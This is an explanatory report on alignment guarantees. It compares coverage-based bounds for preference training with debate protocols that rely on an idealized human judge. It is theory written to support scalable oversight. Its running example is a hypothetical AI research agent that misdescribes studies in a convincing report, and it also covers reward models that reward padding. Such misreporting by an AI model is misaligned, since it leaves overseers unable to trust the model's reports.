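# Alignment guarantees relative to an idealized judge, compared with guarantees from data coverage

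## What a guarantee promises, and against whose judgment

An alignment guarantee is a theorem that, under certain conditions, a trained AI system's answers will agree to some stated degree with what a particular person or procedure would count as good. Researchers have worked on two main kinds. Under a coverage guarantee, the system does nearly as well as any behavior that is well represented in a fixed record of human choices. Under a guarantee relative to an idealized judge, the system gives the answer that a person with little time would reach if one could consult her without limit, or if stronger systems helped her. Both respond to the same problem in how developers train today's language models.

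### Training on preferences, and where it strains

A policy is a rule that maps a question to an answer or an action; here it is usually a language model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the usual training procedure, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as their example. Developers first pre-train a large language model. They then draw prompts from a stored collection, have existing models write several responses to each, and ask a human labeler to rank the responses. These rankings are the preference data, a fixed record of which answers the raters preferred. The developers use this data to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, to give higher scores to the answers raters preferred. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model toward answers with high scores.

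In preference training, a rater only has to recognize the better answer, not write the ideal one. This makes the method convenient but limits it to tasks people can judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them, and here preference training works. For a third kind of task, a person cannot judge the answer even with an explanation attached, because the flaw is too subtle to find unaided. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the problem of rewarding the right behavior on this third kind of task "scalable oversight", and gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

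For example, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 open problems, largely the work of an unreleased model. Four days later, in *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs and fourteen that had needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier. They also found that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the whole release pollution. Their paper is a polemic, and they have argued since 1979 that a proof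 becomes credible only through human reading, but they are right that human attention is the scarce resource.

Suppose a developer asked raters to choose between two such manuscripts. Most raters could go only by the length, the layout and the confidence of the prose, so the reward model would learn to score only those features. Lean takes over much of the checking, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the October results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution. Judging a literature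 review or a policy proposal is harder because no proof checker exists for either.

### A research agent and its studies

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use an example from such a field, and this report uses a simplified version of it throughout. An AI research agent has finished a project in the quantitative social sciences. Its paper depends on the claim that the published studies support a certain conclusion, for example that a particular statistical assumption is justified. The judge is an expert who can read any one study and decide whether it is sound and whether it supports the conclusion, but the field contains far more studies than she has time to read. Everyone involved agrees that the claim is true if a majority of the studies are both sound and supportive.

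The agent has read all the literature and the judge has not, so a report that misdescribes the literature may look just as good to the judge as an honest one.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Any guarantee about the agent has to specify four things. The standard is the person or procedure whose verdict counts as correct. The comparator is what the agent's performance is measured against. The scope is either every question or an average over some distribution of questions. The conditions are whatever must be true of the data, the judge, the question or the training for the theorem to apply. Most disagreements about a guarantee's value concern one of these parts, often the standard, which is the easiest to overlook.

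The framework of Zhu and colleagues shows all four in one line. Write r\*(s, a) for the human rater's true score for answer a to question s, π\* for the policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer, and π̂ for the policy that training produced. Write μ for the distribution of questions. The quantity to bound is

SubOpt(π̂) = E<sub>s∼μ</sub> [ r\*(s, π\*(s)) − r\*(s, π̂(s)) ],

the average score that the trained policy loses against the best one. The standard is r\*. The comparator is π\*, or more generally any policy that the preference data covers, where coverage means how well the data represents the answers that policy would give. The scope is an average over μ, so the agent could be wrong about every question on some obscure topic as long as μ seldom produces that topic. Among the conditions are coverage itself, a large enough number of comparisons, and an assumption about how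 raters choose.

That last assumption deserves a closer look, because the judge enters through it. For two answers a₀ and a₁, Zhu and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which

P(rater prefers a₁) = e<sup>r\*(s, a₁)</sup> / ( e<sup>r\*(s, a₀)</sup> + e<sup>r\*(s, a₁)</sup> ).

When two answers have equal scores, the rater's choice is a coin flip, and when one leads by a point, the rater prefers it about 73% of the time. The model treats raters' slips as noise around a true score, and the noise averages out with more comparisons. A mistake that raters make consistently does not average out, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from a preference. If raters reliably favor the research report with the longer bibliography, then r\* is higher for long bibliographies. The theorem still holds in that case, but by its standard a policy that pads bibliographies is better.

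Such consistent mistakes are realistic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when people try to verify the output of models more capable than themselves.

A coverage guarantee is stated in terms of data, and the judge it relies on is the rater as she actually chose, on the day, with the time she had. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that preference training fits a model to the supervisor's "*immediate*, *superficial* volition" and misses her extrapolated volition. The latter term, borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, means roughly what she would want with fuller knowledge and reflection.

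### Replacing the rater

The second kind of guarantee keeps the judge but changes how one may use her. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a function H that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. Later papers treat this function as an oracle, a term from computability theory for a black box that answers each query in a single step. The human-judgment oracle H is the judge modeled this way. In the running example, each query to H is a question about one study: is it sound, and does it support the conclusion?

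A procedure M decides what to ask the oracle and what to do with the replies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats M as a set of rules and instructions in natural language. The paper's oracle can also include other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings, and in one version its answers are random because people do not always answer the same question the same way. For the research agent, M goes through every study in the field, puts each one to the judge, and returns the majority verdict. M(H) is the verdict of this procedure with this judge. The procedure is the idealized evaluator, and it may consult the judge as often as it needs. Nobody intends to run it in full, since the judge would have to read the entire literature, but its verdict is well defined, so a theorem can refer to it.

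In the four-part form the two kinds of guarantee now look like this:

| | Coverage guarantee | Guarantee relative to an idealized evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rater's score r\*, as her actual choices reveal it | M(H), the verdict after as many consultations as the procedure needs |
| Comparator | The best policy that the preference data covers | The answer that M(H) would return |
| Scope | An average over questions from μ | Every question of a certain class, or almost all questions from μ |
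| Conditions | Coverage, enough comparisons, raters who choose as the model assumes | Reliable answers from H to small questions, a main question that breaks into such questions, training that reaches the right strategies |

The comparators in the two guarantees differ more than the wording suggests. A policy can match everything in its preference data and still be poor if the data contains only poor answers, whereas a policy that matches M(H) gives the right answer by the chosen standard, however good or bad earlier systems were. But the M(H) guarantee depends on properties of people, questions and training, which are harder to inspect in advance than the dataset properties required for the coverage guarantee.

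Guarantees of the second kind differ in scope. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) aim for a system that answers almost all questions from μ correctly. Li and colleagues prove their result individually for every claim that allows a suitable breakdown into sub-claims.

### Completeness, soundness and equilibrium

The usual idea for proving a guarantee about the verdict of M(H) without running M(H) is to hold a contest. In debate, the best-studied version, one AI system, conventionally called Alice, defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it, under rules that narrow the dispute to a question small enough for the judge to settle. For instance, Bob might pick out a single study that Alice has misdescribed.

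Two properties, completeness and soundness, make such a contest trustworthy. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate defines both with probabilities. Completeness means that if a claim is true, an honest Alice gets it accepted with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false, an honest Bob keeps that probability to at most s, whatever Alice does. The definition requires c > ½ > s. If a constant gap separates c and s, repeating the contest and taking the majority outcome widens it. Under the standard, a claim is true if M(H) accepts it.

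If completeness fails, the judge rejects a correct research paper and good work is lost, but if soundness fails, she certifies a false paper and training rewards the agent for it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues accept the first kind of failure to avoid the second. Their protocol can reject a correct argument when its conclusion is sensitive to tiny changes in the sub-claims, and they describe this as erring "on the side of safety".

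Both properties describe what honest play can achieve, but they do not settle what a trained system will do. To address that, the papers use game theory. In the basic form of equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hoped that in all Nash equilibria of debate, both sides try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hope depends on their central claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

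Later work specifies the type of equilibrium. In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one no matter what the opponent does, and Li and colleagues prove that honest play has this property in their protocol. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and picks the best reply. The soundness result of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues is of this type. For any fixed way in which Alice might lie, some Bob with comparable computing power beats her on average, but they construct that Bob from Alice's strategy, so a new way of lying may require a different Bob.

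### Three complexity classes

Researchers use classes from complexity theory to describe how hard a question these methods can handle. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. For example, checking a completed Sudoku grid of any size against the rules is in P.

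NP contains the problems where a "yes" comes with a proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether an unfinished grid has a solution is in NP, because the finished grid is the proof. Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that finding the solution can be painstaking while checking it takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP lie outside P. In late November 2026, AI systems were settling one famous conjecture after another, but this one was still open, at least publicly.

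PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the running time is extremely long. The standard example is deciding who wins Go under perfect play when the rules cap the number of turns. A computer can explore one line of play at a time, keep only that line in memory and reuse the space for the next. The answer seems to have no short proof, because a winning strategy has to work against every sequence of replies.

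The three complexity classes match the three levels of supervision described earlier. If H answers questions directly, supervision reaches P, and if a model proposes an answer that H then checks, it reaches NP. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE. They stress that these are analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. The analogy illustrates how a judge who can only score a finished game may still learn who was winning, provided both players are strong enough.

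### One label for several proposals

"Idealized evaluator" is a descriptive label for a family of proposals whose evaluators are not all the same. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate uses the phrase "extremely extensive human reflection", which amounts to one long chain of reasoning in which a person could have checked every step. Irving and colleagues treat the full reason for an answer as the tree of all possible arguments and counterarguments, with the judge, H, deciding at the end of each branch. Li and colleagues use a tree of claims and sub-claims, where the judge rules only on the smallest. In amplification, a related approach, the evaluator is a person who can split a question and give the parts to capable assistants.

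These evaluators could disagree about the same question even if the judge never changed her mind. Suppose she has ruled on every study in the field. A procedure that counts the studies might accept the research agent's claim, while one that gives more weight to large studies might reject it. Both procedures use the same H but a different M. A guarantee relative to M(H) therefore depends on two choices, whom to ask and how to combine her answers. Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree on the combining rule at the beginning of the debate, and that a human can easily verify that the rule is valid for the question. This is plausible for a majority vote over studies. For a question like whether a company should release a new model, someone would first have to write down a rule that the others accept.

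## The case for certifying only what the preference data covers

Defenders of coverage guarantees hold that a developer should promise only what the recorded preferences support. Such a guarantee needs no procedure M and no agreed rule for combining a judge's answers. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that learns a policy from past data without trying anything new. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, an algorithm that experiments can do harm, especially early on, when it has learned little. Learning from logged data avoids that risk, but the log contains nothing about decisions that nobody took.

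The main tool is pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest value under the worst estimate consistent with the data. Online learners usually favor options whose value is uncertain, because trying them provides information. An offline learner cannot collect that information, so choosing an uncertain option adds risk without that benefit.

### Three answers, one with two ratings

Suppose the research agent can submit one of three reports on the same question, and past raters have scored each between 0 and 1. Reports A and B average 0.6 and 0.7, each over 1,000 ratings. Report C averages 0.95, but only two people have rated it. A developer who goes by the averages would have the agent submit C.

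Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent measurements, shows how far to trust each average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the average of n ratings. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, which gives these intervals:

| Report | Ratings | Average | Half-width | Interval on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.043 | 0.557 to 0.643 |
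| B | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.043 | 0.657 to 0.743 |
| C | 2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0 to 1 |

A pessimistic developer compares the lower ends of the intervals and submits B. Write R(x) for the true mean of report x and R⁻(x) for the lower end of its interval. B has the highest lower end, so R(B) ≥ R⁻(B) ≥ R⁻(x) for any report x, and therefore

R(x) − R(B) ≤ R(x) − R⁻(x).

The right-hand side depends only on x, the report that B has to match, so uncertainty about the other reports does not weaken the guarantee as long as the intervals hold. When x is A, the right-hand side is at most 0.086, twice the half-width. When x is C, it can be as large as 1, the full width of the scale, so there is no meaningful guarantee relative to C.

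B may still be the wrong choice. If C really deserves 0.95, a pessimistic developer loses 0.25. The argument for accepting that loss is that a language model can write an enormous number of answers that few or no people have rated. Some of them will have high estimated scores by chance, and a developer who always takes the highest estimate will keep selecting them.

Real preference data consists of comparisons rather than scores, which makes the problem harder. Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. They also carry less information. If raters followed the Bradley–Terry–Luce model and the true scores were 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A, they would prefer B only 52.5% of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality still leaves a margin of 4.3 percentage points around the observed share, so A might be better.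 Ruling that out takes about 3,000 comparisons.

### From three answers to a language model

Nobody can rate every answer a language model might give, so a useful theorem has to let ratings of some answers count as evidence about others. Zhu and colleagues do this with a linear reward. They describe each question and answer by a list of d known numbers, the features φ(s, a), and assume that the rater's score is a weighted sum of them:

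r<sub>θ</sub>(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a).

Only the weights θ are unknown. The true weights are θ\*, so r\* is r<sub>θ\*</sub>. For a language model, the features usually come from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed. The theorem treats these features as fixed, although InstructGPT's developers kept training them.

The next step is to estimate the weights from the n comparisons. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the set of weights that makes the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Developers normally train reward models the same way.

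How accurate θ̂ is depends on what the raters compared. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the difference between the feature lists of the two answers in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of the matrices x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>. This matrix records which feature differences raters have seen, and how often. Leaving out a small correction that keeps Σ invertible, Zhu and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ

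‖θ̂ − θ\*‖<sub>Σ</sub> ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ),

where C is a universal constant. The norm on the left, √(u<sup>T</sup>Σu) for an error u, measures error only in directions that comparisons have tested. If the two answers in every comparison had equally long bibliographies, the weight on bibliography length could be wildly wrong and the bound would still hold.

The quantity γ shrinks as the possible range of scores grows. When one answer is far better than the other, raters choose it almost every time, so their choices provide little information about how much better it is. In the theorem, 1/γ equals 2 + e<sup>LB</sup> + e<sup>−LB</sup>, where L limits the size of the features and B the size of the weights. Raising LB from 1 to 5 increases 1/γ from about 5 to about 150, so reaching the same accuracy takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons.

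The pessimistic learner then considers all the weights within the stated distance of θ̂, a confidence set that contains θ\* with probability at least 1 − δ. For each policy, it finds the weights in this set that give the policy its lowest average score, and it picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. Scores are measured relative to a reference vector v, because only differences between scores matter. For example, comparing answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) gives no information about the weight on the first feature. The first answer therefore seems to have no coverage when measured from zero, but it has good coverage when measured from (1, 0). Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

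The resulting policy π̂ satisfies, up to the same correction,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ) · ‖ Σ<sup>−1/2</sup> E<sub>s∼μ</sub>[ φ(s, π\*(s)) − v ] ‖.

The square root is the statistical error, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The other factor, the coverage term, is small if raters have often compared answers that differ in the direction of π\*'s average features, and it grows without limit if they never have. The proof uses the same inequality as the choice among A, B and C, so we can again replace π\* with any other policy on both sides. Even if the data doesn't cover the best policy, π̂ nearly matches every policy that the data covers well.

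Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For every method, there is some problem with a coverage term of at most Λ on which the method loses at least on the order of Λ√(d/n).

Nobody can run this algorithm exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues list approximations, including a penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT to keep the trained policy close to the original model. Their theorem gives a reason to use that penalty but does not prove anything about its effect on a real network.

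### How one comparison can mislead the plain estimate

Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers where training directly on θ̂, without pessimism, fails even with plenty of data. Suppose the four answers are versions of the agent's report that differ in two features: whether the report announces a surprising finding, which has a true weight of −1, and whether it lists the studies it excluded, which has a true weight of 0.1.

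| Report | Surprising finding | Lists exclusions | True score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | yes | yes | −0.9 | n − 1, all with a₂ |
| a₂ | yes | no | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | no | no | 0 | one, with a₂ |
| a₄ | no | yes | 0.1 | none |

The single comparison between a₂ and a₃ is the only evidence about surprising findings. The rater should prefer a₃, but under the choice model she picks a₂ about 27% of the time. If she does, the maximum-likelihood estimate gives surprising findings a positive weight, because no other comparison offsets her choice. Either a₁ or a₂ then has the highest estimated score, and the developer loses at least one point compared with a₄, the best report.

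More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ do not help, because both announce a surprising finding. In the proof, the unlucky choice has probability above 0.26, the remaining comparisons are typical with probability at least 0.5, and the loss is at least 1, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large n is. The theorem is stated for every n above 1, but the step about typical comparisons assumes n above 500.

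Pessimism avoids this problem. Only one comparison tests the weight for surprising findings, so the confidence set still contains weights that give a₁ and a₂ very low scores. But the score of a₄ depends on the weight for listing exclusions, which raters have tested n − 1 times by comparing a₁ with a₂. The data therefore covers a₄ well even though nobody rated it, and the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

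The example is contrived in that the number of comparisons between a₂ and a₃ stays at one while n grows. If even 1% of the comparisons tested surprising findings, the plain estimate would eventually get the weight right. But large preference datasets do contain rare features, and optimization tends to find whichever of them the reward model overrates. Zhu and colleagues connect their result to an effect other researchers have observed in practice, where the true reward rises at first and then falls as training pushes a policy toward a high learned reward.

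### Covering one policy or all of them

An agent that takes many steps needs a definition of coverage that includes the situations it gets into. Jiang and Xie compare two frequencies. One is how often policy π meets situation s and takes action a there, written d<sup>π</sup>(s, a), and the other is how often that pair appears in the data, d<sup>D</sup>(s, a). The coverage coefficient, which they also call the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio between them:

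C<sub>π</sub> = max<sub>s,a</sub> d<sup>π</sup>(s, a) / d<sup>D</sup>(s, a).

If the policy drops outlying studies in 10% of cases and this happens in only 1% of cases in the data, C<sub>π</sub> is at least 10. If it never happens in the data, C<sub>π</sub> is infinite. Single-policy coverage means this coefficient is bounded for one comparator policy, and all-policy coverage means it is bounded for every policy the learner might output.

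Pessimism accounts for this difference. Jiang and Xie prove two guarantees in which the loss grows with √(C/n). For a learner that acts on its point estimates, C is the largest coefficient of any policy in the class, and for a pessimistic learner it is the coefficient of the comparator alone. The first can be far larger than the second. Suppose a project consists of 20 successive two-way choices, and each sequence of choices ends in a different place. There are 2<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, so whatever the data looks like, at least one has a coefficient of more than a million. A log of competent past projects could still cover a good sequence very well.

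In such multi-step problems the learner usually cannot compute C<sub>π</sub>, because it depends on how the environment reacts to the policy. Jiang and Xie therefore describe a method that does not need it, in which the learner keeps every value function consistent with the data and scores each policy by the one that gives it the lowest value. The method assumes that the candidate value functions include every policy's true value function, which a developer who has only the log cannot easily check.

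### What recent results add

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study raters who compare two complete runs of an agent rather than individual steps. Each run has H steps, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the goal is to maximize the total. The policy their pessimistic algorithm learns falls short of the best policy by on the order of H²√(C/n), where C is the best policy's coverage coefficient and the constants depend on the model of how raters choose. For raters who instead give each run a numerical score, they prove a matching lower bound, so the rate is the best possible in that setting.

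Their other main result is less encouraging for the coverage position. If a run succeeds only when every step succeeds, and the data records only the final outcome, a small coverage coefficient is no longer enough. Ren and Xie construct problems in which C is at most 2, yet any learner given n recorded runs of H steps still loses at least ¼(1 − n·2<sup>1−H</sup>) in the worst case. Each individual choice appears often in the data, but the complete correct sequence almost never does, as when someone tries random combinations on a lock. For 30 steps, reducing the worst-case loss below ⅛ takes more than 268 million recorded runs. A research paper that is sound only if every step of its analysis is sound fits this description closely. Ratings of individual steps would remove this obstacle, but someone would have to judge each step.

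Explicit pessimism may be unnecessary when training already penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far a policy's answers have moved from those of a reference policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that, under single-policy coverage, a standard algorithm with this penalty reaches a "fast" rate without pessimism, meaning that the loss falls roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n. However, the bound contains a factor that is exponential in the penalty setting and the number of steps. Adding pessimism removes this factor. The comparator also becomes the best policy under the penalized objective, so a policy that gives excellent answers far from the reference is no longer the target. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) goes in a similar direction, with an offline analysis that covers more general choice models than Bradley–Terry–Luce.

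Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue against relying on the penalty because they think it is too lenient toward some policies and too strict toward good ones that differ from the data. They make the reward model itself pessimistic instead. After ordinary training, they fine-tune it to lower the scores of the answers it would select as the best of several samples, while still fitting the recorded preferences. They prove that selecting answers with this model does about as well as selecting with any other reward model, provided the data covers the resulting policy. On a standard summarization dataset, their method raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

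### Why uncovered answers stay uncertified

No method, however clever, can certify an answer that nobody has rated, such as C, and the proof is short. The failure to certify C is therefore not a result of pessimism being too cautious.

Suppose that in two possible worlds, A has a true score of 0.6 and B of 0.7, and raters choose between them with the same probabilities. C scores 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. The data contains no ratings of C, so it looks the same in both worlds, and any method returns C with the same probability p in both. In the first world, the method's expected loss is at least 0.7p, because returning C instead of B loses 0.7. In the second, it is at least 0.3(1 − p), because returning A or B instead of C loses at least 0.3. Whatever p is, the expected loss is at least 0.21 in one of the two worlds, and more ratings of A and B do not reduce this bound.

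Certificates have the same problem. Suppose a method sometimes certifies that C scores at least 0.5. It does so equally often in both worlds, and in the first world the claim is false. If the method may be wrong with probability at most δ, it can therefore certify the claim with probability at most δ, even in the second world, where the claim is true.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a finer version that applies to partial coverage. The developer has a reward model with a known average error and a base model that supplies the answers. For any algorithm and a wide range of coverage levels, there is some true reward on which the algorithm must lose an amount corresponding to the coverage level. Steier (2025) surveys results of this kind in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* and notes that when the coverage coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without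 further assumptions.

The linear reward is one such assumption. Nobody rated a₄ in the four-report example, but if scores are weighted sums of features, a₄ must beat a₃ by as much as a₁ beats a₂, which rules out one of the two worlds. The evidence about a₄ is only as good as the features. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence, and applying them to features from a language model's last layers comes close to that.

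### What the position has in its favor

Under the coverage position, a rater only has to choose between answers, with probabilities that follow the assumed curve. She does not have to split a question into parts, answer the parts reliably, or agree in advance on how to combine them. The curve is still an assumption, but it concerns her observable choices rather than how she reasons.

The coverage approach also gives finite-sample bounds, which hold for the number of comparisons a developer has. The constant C in the theorem of Zhu and colleagues has no stated value, so the bound can't be turned into a percentage for a particular language model. It does show how the loss changes with the number of comparisons, the number of features and the coverage term. In the one-step setting, a developer can compute the coverage term for a proposed policy before raters make any choices, because Σ depends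 only on which pairs they will see. Steier recommends that developers estimate coverage and, if it is poor, wait for more data before deploying the policy.

Finally, coverage-based guarantees involve only one learner and one dataset. Their theorems don't require two trained systems to reach an equilibrium, or assume that training explores widely enough to find the strategies an honest debater would need. Optimization can still fail in practice, but a developer can at least test the finished policy against the pessimistic estimate.

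### Can a stronger model fill the gap?

The weakness of this position is that people mostly rate answers at about the level people can write. The best policy that such data covers may only match a very good human, while developers want to train systems that go further. Defenders of the coverage position reply that nobody needs to write superhuman answers by hand, because a developer can sample them from a strong model, show them to raters, and add the ratings to the data.

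*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies a learner that can interact with a pre-trained model only by drawing samples from it. The paper proves that the learner can use its data efficiently even if the model does not cover near-optimal answers, but that coverage sets a lower limit on the running time of any algorithm in this framework. If a model writes an adequate proof once in ten million attempts, the developer will have to draw a vast number of samples to find one worth showing to a rater. Under further assumptions about the model's internal representation, the requirement weakens to coverage of individual tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time.

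Two techniques help with the same shortage of data. A developer can use features to draw conclusions about unrated answers from rated ones, as with a₄. The developer can also collect new comparisons where they are most useful. Zhu and colleagues' rule is to ask raters to compare the two answers whose feature difference the existing data covers worst. In the running example, a developer who had seen only two ratings of C would collect more.

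OpenAI's October release suggests that the supply of answers is no longer the main difficulty in mathematics. It is harder to say what happens when raters cannot tell whether those answers are right.

Suppose report C reads well and cites many studies but misdescribes half of them, and no rater notices. The developer follows the recommended procedure and collects 10,000 ratings of C, which again average 0.95. The half-width falls from 0.96 to about 0.014, and the pessimistic choice switches from B to C. When C had only two ratings, the wide interval kept the developer from choosing it. Better coverage removed that protection by giving a precise estimate of C's average rating, which doesn't reflect its accuracy. The theorem still holds, as it does when raters reward padded bibliographies.

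The two-worlds argument applies here too, and this time unlimited data does not help. In one world raters prefer C because it is correct, and in the other because it is confidently written. If their choices are the same in both, no method that uses only such choices can tell the worlds apart. Features do not help either, since they carry the raters' mistake over to unrated answers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) analyzes the effect of such errors when developers train against an imperfect reward. The gap between the ideal result and the actual one grows as the reward error increases and as the KL penalty weakens. A developer who distrusts the raters can therefore limit the damage by keeping the policy close to the base model, but this gives up much of the improvement that the strong model's answers were supposed to bring.

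Within the coverage framework, the developer could discard ratings on questions that are too hard for the raters and use features to extend their judgments from easier questions. This turns the labeling problem into a coverage problem, because the remaining data doesn't cover the hard questions. The guarantee then depends on the assumption that scores relate to features in the same way on hard questions as on easy ones, which the raters cannot test because they cannot judge the hard questions.

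## The case for debate when the debaters have unlimited computing power

Report C won over the raters because none of them noticed it misdescribes half of its studies. In a debate, the attacking system, Bob, could name one of those studies, and the judge would have to open only that one. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, Alice and Bob each state an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements before the judge picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss. Developers need the debate only during training, and afterwards the system can just give its opening answer.

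The theorem that debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE requires only a judge who can check small steps. It puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so they can always play perfectly.

### Sixteen studies, one of them read

Suppose the field has only 16 studies, and Alice has to show that at least nine are good, meaning both sound and supportive. The judge would count seven if she read them all, but Alice claims nine. In each round, Alice splits the disputed studies into two halves and states how many good ones each contains. Bob picks a half whose count he says is wrong, and the next round covers only that half.

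| Round | Studies under dispute | Alice's split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 5 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 1–8 |
| 2 | 1–8 | 3 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 1–4 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 3–4 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 4 |

By the end, Alice is committed to the claim that study 4 is good. The judge reads study 4 and finds that it isn't, so Bob wins. The judge's only other task is to check that each of Alice's splits adds up to the number Alice gave before.

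Alice loses because if her total is too high, at least one of the two halves that add up to it must be too high as well, so Bob always has a half to challenge. She could have put the whole lie into one half in round 1 instead of spreading it over both, but Bob could then have picked that half. If she had truthfully said seven, the judge would have confirmed her claim about a single study, whichever halves Bob picked. Each round halves the number of studies in dispute, so 1,024 studies take ten rounds and a million take about 20, and the judge still reads only one study.

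Irving and colleagues use the same game to count the prime numbers below 2<sup>n</sup>. The judge adds and subtracts for n rounds and then checks whether a single number is prime.

### From counting to PSPACE

The game also works for other long computations. A computation is a memory whose contents change step by step. Alice states the contents at the halfway point and at the end, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

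Suppose the memory, including the machine's place in its program, holds 1,000 bits. A computation that eventually stops can't have the same memory contents twice, because it would then repeat forever, so it takes at most 2<sup>1000</sup> steps. After 1,000 rounds of halving, one step is left. Alice writes 1,000 bits of memory in each round, or about a million bits in all. In general, a memory of S bits leads to a debate of about S² bits, however long the computation runs. For a problem in PSPACE, S grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, so the length of the debate is also bounded by a fixed power.

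Irving and colleagues prove the theorem in two lines by citing a textbook result. For every problem in PSPACE there is a quick check H such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> ∃x<sub>2</sub> … H(q, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1.

In words, there is a first statement x<sub>0</sub> such that, for every reply x<sub>1</sub>, there is a further statement x<sub>2</sub>, and so on, until H accepts. This is the definition of a winning strategy for Alice, who chooses the statements marked ∃ while Bob chooses those marked ∀. With a fixed number of turns, debate can solve only problems up to some level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts at P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. It can't solve problems outside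 PSPACE under these rules, because a computer could work out the winner with only enough memory for one transcript, as in the Go example.

The result is older than the proposal to use it on AI systems. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied imaginary machines that branch as they run. At some steps the machine succeeds if at least one branch succeeds, and at others only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. To check that a long computation leads from one state to another, their machine guesses a state in the middle and verifies both halves in parallel. In a debate, Alice supplies the middle state and Bob picks the half that is wrong, so only that half needs to be checked.

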